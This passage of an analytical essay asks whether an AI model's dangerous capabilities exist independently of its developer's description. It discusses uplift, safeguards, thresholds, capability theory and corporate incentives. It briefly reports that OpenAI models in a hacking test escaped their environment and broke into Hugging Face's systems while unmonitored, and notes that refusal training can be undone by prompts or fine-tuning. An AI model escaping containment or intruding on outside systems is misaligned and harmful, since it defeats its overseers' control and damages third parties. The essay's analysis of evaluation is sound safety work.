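# Are a frontier AI model's dangerous capabilities a fact independent of how its developer describes them?

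## What does it mean to call an AI model dangerous?

In debates about AI safety, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test each new one for such abilities. They publish the results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards and which some companies call a model card. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. Critics of the AI companies hear warnings like this as marketing, because they imply that a model able to help arm a state must be a very good product.

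The two statements concern the same model, and they may not conflict, since a company can say something true because it helps sell the product. Part of the trouble is that people use "dangerous" for at least five things: a score on a test, a capability, the uplift a particular person gets, the product as the company sells it, and the risk that someone comes to harm. A harmless example makes these easier to tell apart. Suppose a student in a teaching laboratory is growing baker's yeast, the cultures keep dying, and there is an AI model that is good at working out why experiments fail.

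### Five things in one word

Testers could write two hundred short accounts of failed yeast experiments, ask the model for the cause of each, and count the right answers. A fixed set of questions or tasks like this, scored the same way for every model, is called a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has entries for two benchmarks of laboratory work, TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA Open-Ended. A model's score depends on the questions and the marking scheme as well as on the model. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, slightly below the 0.80 that the company treats as notable and below the 0.82 of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme, and did not count it as a real loss of ability.

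That judgement only makes sense if the model has a capability distinct from its score. The capability is what the model can do across all yeast problems, including those no tester thought of, when someone gets its best work out of it. Getting that best work, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, is called elicitation. In Anthropic's experience, getting top scientific performance from a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often several attempts, and performance falls off fast when the model is steered clumsily. So a score can understate the capability. It can also overstate what the model manages in practice, because test questions are tidier than laboratory work, which Anthropic gives as a reason for discounting impressive results.

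Rescuing yeast is not dangerous, but the same skill can be used for harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists guiding laboratory experiments among the abilities that drive research forward and could also help people with little expertise recreate biological threats. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, an impressive skill that weakens no such constraint is not dangerous.

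Whether a model removes an obstacle depends on who is using it. Uplift is how much better a given person does at a given task with the model than with a stated baseline, which is whatever that person would otherwise use, such as the internet or an older model. The yeast student, who has only a textbook and a search engine, may save a term's work. A technician with twenty years of lab experience would have smelled the contamination on the first morning, and so would get no uplift from the model. Musheno compares this to a ladder that each actor has already partly built from expertise, money, equipment and materials. AI adds some of the missing rungs, so the same model can take one person to the top and leave another hardly higher than before.

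Researchers measure uplift with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the baseline. Anthropic ran a small one on chemical weapons, in which seven chemists with doctorates worked with Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. The choice of baseline can greatly affect the result. Suppose another company releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify, that diagnoses sick yeast just as well as the first model. If the baseline now includes this free model, the first model's uplift for the student falls to about zero, even though the first model hasn't changed. Its uplift over the internet alone stays the same.

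The student will probably never use the model without safeguards. Companies sell a product in which safeguards (refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring) restrict what users can get from the model. For testing, they also keep an unsafeguarded model, a version with the refusals and filters removed or reduced. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, have the same trained parameters but very different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, programs that watch for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it.

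Anthropic admitted that it had prioritized these classifiers' coverage over their precision to launch sooner, so a question about dying yeast might well have triggered one in June. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company was cutting biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. A student who asked again that month could have received a better answer even if the model had become no more capable.

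Outside testers have seen the same split in an OpenAI model. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants of one model checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) under different safeguards. An early variant with the outer classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of hazardous biology requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along. During the testing period, whether GPT-6.2 Astra "would help" with such a request therefore depended on the variant.

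Risk is the widest of the five, and the one most people have in mind when they ask whether a model is dangerous. It covers how likely harm is and how bad it would be. For the yeast student, the worst outcome is another week of dead cultures. To make a weapon, somebody has to want one, bypass the safeguards, obtain materials and a place to work, succeed, and escape notice while doing so. In its post on biology, OpenAI called physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded abilities, for example by stealing the parameters, but judges that such states are not currently making this a priority. It concludes that the catastrophic risk from new kinds of weapon is low, but higher than for any previous model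 and very uncertain. That conclusion depends in good part on the priorities of foreign governments, which no test of the model could reveal.

### The companies' thresholds

The developers' safety policies try to turn all this into lines that a model either has or has not crossed. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in such a policy, that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, which the company defines separately for each field. In plain words they come to this:

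| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, a known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team | Taking a new weapon of this sort from design to use without one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
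| High, biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | Novices with a basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give |
| Critical, biology and chemistry (OpenAI) | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat; or, with the model connected to equipment, producing a new or regulated one with no human involved |
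| High, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Anyone who attacks computer systems | Attacking on a larger scale, because the model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws |
| Critical, cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Anyone who can state a goal | Finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them with no human involved; or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack |

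None of the six thresholds is a test score. CB-1 and OpenAI's biological High threshold both describe uplift for someone close to a novice, but only OpenAI's specifies a baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because that baseline excludes rival models from the past few years, a model can be High even if a free open-weight model gives the same help. CB-2 depends on which human experts are currently scarce, so it depends on the labour market as much as on the software. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity comes closest to describing the model by itself, since the model must do the work with nobody guiding it.

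A model can cross a danger threshold and still be released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical, the highest level, also needs them during development. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity and described the protections it had added. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models that followed in November were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

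Anthropic places Mythos 5 at CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2. Even the CB-1 placement is partly a decision, because Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes and chose to treat it as if it does. It called its negative answer on CB-2 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

### One company, four jobs

Buyers and regulators can obtain and test most products themselves, but a frontier model usually sits on its developer's computers. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release because OpenAI gave it access. The developer also runs most of the tests, sets the threshold for judging the results, and writes the announcement. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5 evaluations in-house, with outside evaluators contributing, and one of its officers makes the final determination. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends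 safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

The companies can change their own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0 of its policy, introduced in February, as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's history that version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That version took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the company published its conclusion that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, although its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

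An outsider who doubts a company's statement therefore often has little to check it against except the same company's other statements, though this doesn't show that the statements are false. Developers may exaggerate what a model can do, but they can also underestimate it, and a low estimate doesn't limit the model's actual capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

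A hacking claim can be tested in that way, whether or not anyone wants the test. Most claims about weapons can't, because nobody will build the weapon to find out, so people have to rely more on the developer's description. Suppose Anthropic had trained exactly the same model but had written in June that Mythos 5 could help nobody make a weapon, or that it could help everybody. Which of these would have stayed the same: the test scores, the capability, the uplift for a particular person, the product with its safeguards, or the risk of actual harm?

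## Is a dangerous capability a fact about the model alone?

Anthropic had already trained Mythos 5 when it published the model's system card in June, so a different card would not have changed the model's parameters. Whether it would have changed the danger depends on what a dangerous capability is. If it is simply something the parameters can do, anyone who tests the model well enough should find it, whatever Anthropic wrote. But if it also depends on who is using the model, what other resources they have and who is trying to stop them, it can change while the parameters stay the same.

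Philosophers have long puzzled over what it means to be able to do something that one isn't doing. One answer, which goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, is that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted this answer to language models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried".

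### If it tried

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may just have been lucky, so a fair test needs many vases. Models need repeated tests for the same reason. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores the question and picks each piece of its answer at random. It would eventually produce a perfect diagnosis of a dying yeast culture, but nobody would conclude from this that it can diagnose problems with yeast.

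They set no figure for how often a model must succeed, because the required rate depends on the ability. With hate speech, they note, people may worry if a model produces it in any situation. With weapons or hacking, the rate must depend a good deal on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A hacker can run ten candidate exploits and keep the one that works. Someone with ten candidate explanations for a failed culture may need weeks in the laboratory to find the right one, so a model that is right one time in ten is much less useful to them.

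A language model may have no intentions, so "tried" needs a definition that doesn't assume them. Harding and Sharadin say that a model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. One way to check this is to change the input. For example, a model asked for 23 + 34 may answer 57. If it was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would also get this sum right, but its answer wouldn't change with the numbers, which shows it isn't adding. Likewise, a model that is diagnosing yeast should change its diagnosis when the description of the culture changes, but not when only the phrasing does. It may still get the diagnosis wrong, since trying doesn't guarantee success.

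Their full definition is that a model can do X if there is at least one set of conditions (a prompt, some tools, some settings) under which it reliably succeeds across the range of relevant tasks when it tries.

High test scores aren't enough to show that a model has a capability, because it may have memorised the answers or found a trick that happens to work. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It relied largely on three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote new examples on which the rules failed, BERT's performance dropped.

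Refusals need separate treatment too. Suppose a model refuses 120 of the 200 yeast questions and gets 72 of the other 80 right. A marker who counts refusals as wrong answers will give it 36%. Harding and Sharadin would exclude the refusals, since the model wasn't trying to diagnose anything, and score it at 72 out of 80, or 90%. But the 80 questions may have been easier than the rest, and Harding and Sharadin caution that a model that tries only a narrow range of questions gives weak evidence about the others.

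Under this definition, a tester can show that a model can do something by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, but showing that it can't requires ruling out every other prompt, tool and setting, and nobody can try them all. A developer's statement that a model cannot help with something therefore needs more support than a statement that it can, and one low score is not much support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, one trained only to continue text, that fails a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs because it can't answer in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show that it has the competence. For similar reasons, Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison of two models gives each one the prompts and settings that suit it best, even if those differ.

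The test for trying doesn't always work. In translation, almost any change to the wording changes the task, so testers have nothing irrelevant left to vary. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and expect that testers will sometimes have to examine the computation inside the model. A simpler problem is that testers may ask the wrong questions. Kevin's success with Yuan vases is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only so far as the two are alike, and a model's score on a written quiz about yeast is evidence of its skill at laboratory work only so far as the quiz resembles that work.

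### Glass in packing material

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be capable of carrying it out. Philosophers discuss a close parallel, a glass packed for shipping. The glass is fragile, meaning it is disposed to break when struck, but it stays whole if someone strikes the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits the example to Johnston and Bird. In their view, the glass is still fragile and the packing only *masks* its fragility, preventing the break without changing anything in the glass.

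Harding and Sharadin take the same view of a model behind a content filter. If the filter caught every harmful output, the product as a whole would be unable to do the harmful task, but the model inside would keep its general ability to do it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fit this description well, since Anthropic has in effect put the same model in two products with different safeguards.

Choi and Gundersen dispute this description of the glass. They hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, which is different from being disposed to break when struck. On their view, Fable 5 can't help with a blocked request, although it could if the classifiers were removed. Both sides still expect the same things to happen to the glass with and without its packing, so a safety test can go ahead without settling the disagreement, as long as the testers state whether the classifiers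 were on.

A model's capabilities without safeguards matter because safeguards can be removed. Thieves who copied Mythos 5's parameters, for example, would have no reason to run Anthropic's classifiers alongside them. Engineers distinguish between removing a hazard and adding protection against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an industrial process that uses inflammable materials. Fire extinguishers help, but as long as the materials are there, unforeseen events can still start a fire.

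Training a model to refuse is less like packing, because it changes the parameters. Harding and Sharadin still think it usually leaves the ability in place and just makes the model less likely to try. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between outputs to train the model. This method changes the parameters much less than earlier training did, and it usually penalises large departures from the original outputs. Modest further training undoes its effects, and some prompts get round them. If the method had removed the knowledge, it would be hard to see how a prompt could bring that knowledge back.

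If refusal training were so good that no prompt could get the model to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin admit that this is a problem for their account. They suggest counting only actions that are practically available to the model, meaning those it has some real probability of producing. Perfect refusal was hypothetical when they wrote, and test results don't easily establish it. The updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's hazardous set, but that result shows only how it responded to the prompts SecureBio tried.

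### The user, the setting and the defences

Harding and Sharadin distinguish "this model can create malware" from "an inexperienced programmer can create malware using this model", and leave claims about users to another paper. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead consider the user. In their early 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying a context.

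Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. Nothing is wrong with the text itself, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A developer can therefore make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

They make a similar argument about biology. They wrote that information about pathogens was readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts for a would-be bioterrorist are getting the materials, growing cultures without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result. AI might help with some of that, but most of the questions would be ones that any biologist might ask, like the yeast student's. They make an exception for outputs that are bad however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material.

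Much of this is an argument about safeguards. If a model can't tell a bad request from a good one, defenders should put most of their effort elsewhere, for instance into email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published soon afterwards, objects that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide where a particular protection should go. Both positions are compatible with there being facts to discover about what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to track how far the best models extend attackers' abilities, with early warning if, say, a model can automate a whole attack, from scanning the victim's social media profiles to hiding the traces afterwards.

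Musheno's ladder, in the CSIS guide, makes the dependence on the user more exact by including a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a user without centrifuges will still be far below the gate. A state with a civilian nuclear industry starts much higher, and the same explanation might save it some time. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, similarly denies that risk is a property of a model in isolation, because the expected harm can change with the conditions of deployment.

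### Uplift as a difference

It looks as if Harding and Sharadin put the capability inside the model while Narayanan and Kapoor put the danger outside it. The two views are compatible, and the easiest way to see this is to write uplift as a difference between two probabilities. For an actor *a*, a task *t* and a baseline *b*:

> uplift = P(*a* succeeds at *t* with the model) − P(*a* succeeds at *t* with *b*)

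The model's ability affects an actor's chance of success with the model. The actor's skills and the defences they face affect the chance of success both with and without the model, and the other tools available help determine the chance without it.

Suppose that 5% of people with biology degrees and ordinary internet access succeed at some laboratory task, compared with 15% of similar people who also have model M. M's uplift is 10 percentage points. A year later, another company releases a free model that raises success without M to 12%. Suppose also that success with M stays at 15%, although in reality people with M might use the free model too and do better. M's uplift is now 3 points, even though M has not changed.

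The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had a similar example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A key has the power to open his front door and loses it when someone changes the lock, although the key has not physically changed. It can still open locks of the old type. M's ability is like the power to open that type of lock, and its uplift is like the power to open one particular door. Whether the key opens that door is just as much a fact, but one has to look at the door as well to find out.

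Defences also change the figures. Suppose the task is to get somebody to click on a phishing link, and the success rates are again 15% with the model and 5% without. A new filter then stops nine in ten of these emails, whether or not the model helped write them. The rates fall to 1.5% and 0.5%, so the uplift drops from 10 percentage points to 1, even though the model writes as well as before.

In the phishing example, people with the model are three times as likely to succeed as people without it, both before and after the filter. Some researchers use this ratio as their measure of uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends it, partly because it allows comparison between studies that score success in different units. A 2026 paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation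 in Frontier Language Models*, has a table of human trials that includes ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, alongside studies that reported differences in average scores.

However, a ratio doesn't show how common success is. Going from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 5 in 10,000 is a fivefold improvement, but it adds only 0.04 percentage points. Going from 40% to 60% multiplies success by just 1.5 but adds 20 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, however rarely people succeed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues consider an infinite ratio a useful flag because it means the model has made something newly possible for that person. The difference in success rates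 is the better measure for estimating how much extra harm to expect.

A single experiment can measure both ability and uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model's results when working alone are evidence about the kind of ability Harding and Sharadin describe, and the difference between people's results with and without the model is the uplift.

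Several baselines could serve as *b*. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds others, including the company's own previous model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favors the post-AI baseline for open-weight releases, on the grounds that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply and easily. In the invented laboratory example, M adds 10 points over the internet but 3 over the free model, and the 7-point difference is the free model's own uplift over the internet.

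A company that reports only the smaller figure can mislead people without lying. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by 3 points, starting from the 5% of people who succeed with the internet alone. Each company can truthfully report an uplift of 3 points over what was already available, though by the end 20% of people succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that using existing models as baselines could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk from AI. Anyone judging the danger needs both figures. A fixed baseline, like the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, would show the full rise, but not how much difference withholding any one of the five models would make, which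 may be what a company deciding on a release most wants to know.

### Choosing a line and crossing it

One objection to this formula is that somebody has to choose the actor, the task and the baseline, and decide how many points of uplift count as dangerous. The model doesn't determine any of these choices. If a developer or regulator can make a dangerous model count as harmless by choosing a different task or baseline, danger seems to be at least partly a convention.

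Harding and Sharadin give some support to this view. They count only the core mathematical function as the model and treat the software around it as background, a choice they call "largely conventional". Someone who counted the content filter as part of the model could deny that the model had the masked ability at all. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, examined the old dispute over whether physical facts determine risk or society constructs it, and concluded that neither view is tenable because risk involves both facts and values. That seems right. Whether 3 points of uplift is tolerable depends on how bad the harm would be and how much good the model does in medicine, and nobody can learn from an uplift trial how to weigh one against the other.

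But choosing a limit doesn't change the amount being measured. A government can set the legal limit for drivers at 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, or at 80, and no experiment can show which is correct. A driver with 65 milligrams is over the first limit and under the second, but has the same amount of alcohol in their blood whichever one the government chooses.

Model M is in the same position. Suppose that one regulator restricts any model with an uplift of at least 5 points over the internet, and another restricts any model with an uplift of at least 5 points over the best free model. M's uplift is 10 points over the internet and 3 over the best free model, so only the first regulator restricts it. Both regulators may have good reasons for their rules, and they can agree on every measurement while disagreeing about what to restrict. If the first regulator announced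 that M's uplift was only 2 points, it would be wrong by its own baseline.

It may also be that nobody knows which side of a threshold a model is on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of grass snakes. Someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous is uncertain, but there is no risk of being poisoned by one because they have no poison. Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether Mythos 5 reaches CB-1 could be similar. There may already be a definite answer, but too little evidence to show what it is.

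The difficulty could also come from how the threshold is worded. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a band of models for which there is no right answer until someone specifies how much help counts. Inside that band the objection is correct, and the verdict is a decision. The band may be wide, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining its risk tolerances in terms that outsiders can verify. Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May when it reworded CB-2. Rewording a threshold can change the verdict on a model, but it doesn't change whether the model meets the old threshold, and anyone who kept a copy of the old wording can still ask that.

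## What can be learned from a developer's own description?

Most people learn that a model has crossed a threshold because its developer tells them. The developer knows the model better than anyone else and also has the most money at stake, so it makes sense to ask what it gains from the announcement. Critics of AI companies usually ask what a company gains by making its model sound dangerous, but it can also gain by making the same model sound harmless.

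### What a developer gains by sounding dangerous

The simplest thing a developer gains by describing its model as dangerous is attention. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compares system cards to the list of side effects in a drug commercial, except that AI companies volunteer theirs. It suggests that they do so because a frightening story is "the best advertising money can't buy". One such story is an anecdote about GPT-4 that the writer Yuval Noah Harari likes to retell. His version closely follows the one in OpenAI's system card, which left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. OpenAI didn't make the story up, but without those details a reader would probably credit the model with more initiative than it had.

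Fear may also attract investors. Olson (2026) calls it "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls the practice "business negging", after the trick of insulting people to attract them. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes Levine's joke that Sam Altman got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation by warning that it would destroy humanity. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling" and wants AI companies to explain the benefits of their tools and justify the costs, as other consumer companies do.

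A warning can also make a company look responsible. When Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public in April 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that the decision served the company's "safety first" image and kept outside experts from checking its claims.

Other critics think the warnings are a distraction. The BBC made this case in an April 2026 article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", which quoted the linguist Emily Bender. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender thinks "unsubstantiated claims of power" draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

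In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk so much about future catastrophes that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with American cigarette executives, who met in a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and with nuclear companies, which played down the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril cites as evidence that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023 and some months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This order of events fits the theory but doesn't show that anyone planned it, and Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed this kind of talk worked than that they agreed on it in secret.

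The best-known charge is regulatory capture. In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic called the unexplained signs of self-awareness in AI systems "inherently very scary" in an essay on "appropriate fear" (*Import AI 431*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the supposed plan, in which Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, eliminating start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

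Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered the charge the first time by pointing to California's SB 53, which Anthropic was supporting. According to The Decoder, Amodei said that the law's drafters had aimed it only at companies making more than $500 million. That answers the simplest form of the charge well, because a law can't crush small rivals if it doesn't apply to them. Lawfare notes, however, that start-ups dispute Amodei's account of how well such laws protect them.

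Sacks thinks that warnings lead to regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they help companies avoid it. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also describes talk of danger as an old tactic for avoiding regulation. Both views could be right if companies want strict rules about future risks and loose ones about present harms. But if either a strict or a weak law would confirm the theory that the warnings were self-serving, we can learn very little from it about what the models can do.

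### What a developer gains by sounding harmless

Tobacco and nuclear companies played down their risks because admitting them was expensive, and AI companies face some of the same expenses. Their own policies require stronger safeguards for a dangerous model, and these cost money and can delay a release. If someone used the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers could use the company's own warning as evidence against it.

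A company whose models worry a government may also have to take them offline, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, the week Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models. The order lasted until 30 June, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

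With its product offline, Anthropic had a strong reason to make it sound harmless, and it did. The government had not explained its concern, but Anthropic believed that someone had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the result as a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. The system card's warning about weapons, published that same week, was about Mythos 5 without safeguards, so the two statements are consistent. But someone who read only the statement would get a very different idea of the danger from someone who read only the warning.

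Safeguards also annoy customers. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's filters too broad, and that keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse carried "real costs". Fortune reports another critic's worry that Amodei's gloomy message is turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centers and making business harder for AI companies. In a reply that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view is a big problem but blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised. If Amodei and this critic are both right that the public's mood is bad for the industry, frightening people hurts AI companies' business even if it also works as advertising.

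Some developers have published very little about their models' dangerous capabilities. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its technical report gave no results from tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. The version that *Nature* published that September added safety tests, mostly of whether the model gives harmful answers. Meta's model card for Llama 4, from April 2025, mentioned expert-designed tests concerning chemical and biological weapons but gave no scores. Both companies were releasing open-weight models, which they could not recall once people had copies, so a finding of serious danger would have been an argument against any release at all. These omissions don't show that either model was dangerous, but they do show that developers don't always advertise danger. A reader who relied only on developers' warnings would hear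 most about the companies that chose to publish them.

### GPT-2

People argued about whether such warnings were sincere before Anthropic existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs about many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. Seven people signed it, including Dario Amodei and Clark, who both later moved to Anthropic.

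The announcement supported both favourable and cynical readings. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that it produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects. It called its release decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also invited excited readers to apply for jobs. Later that month EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI's handling of the release and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

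OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, says that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each version. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples.

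OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published in November, reported that readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The report also said that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

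OpenAI's account of GPT-2's abilities held up well, since other groups built similar models and many readers believed the text. The misuse it feared did not occur during those nine months, but this was a weak test because the full model wasn't yet public. According to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20 by 2024. Willison also quotes Clark's own verdict that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. GPT-2 therefore gives more reason to distrust a developer's predictions of harm than its reports of what a model can do.

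### How much a motive matters

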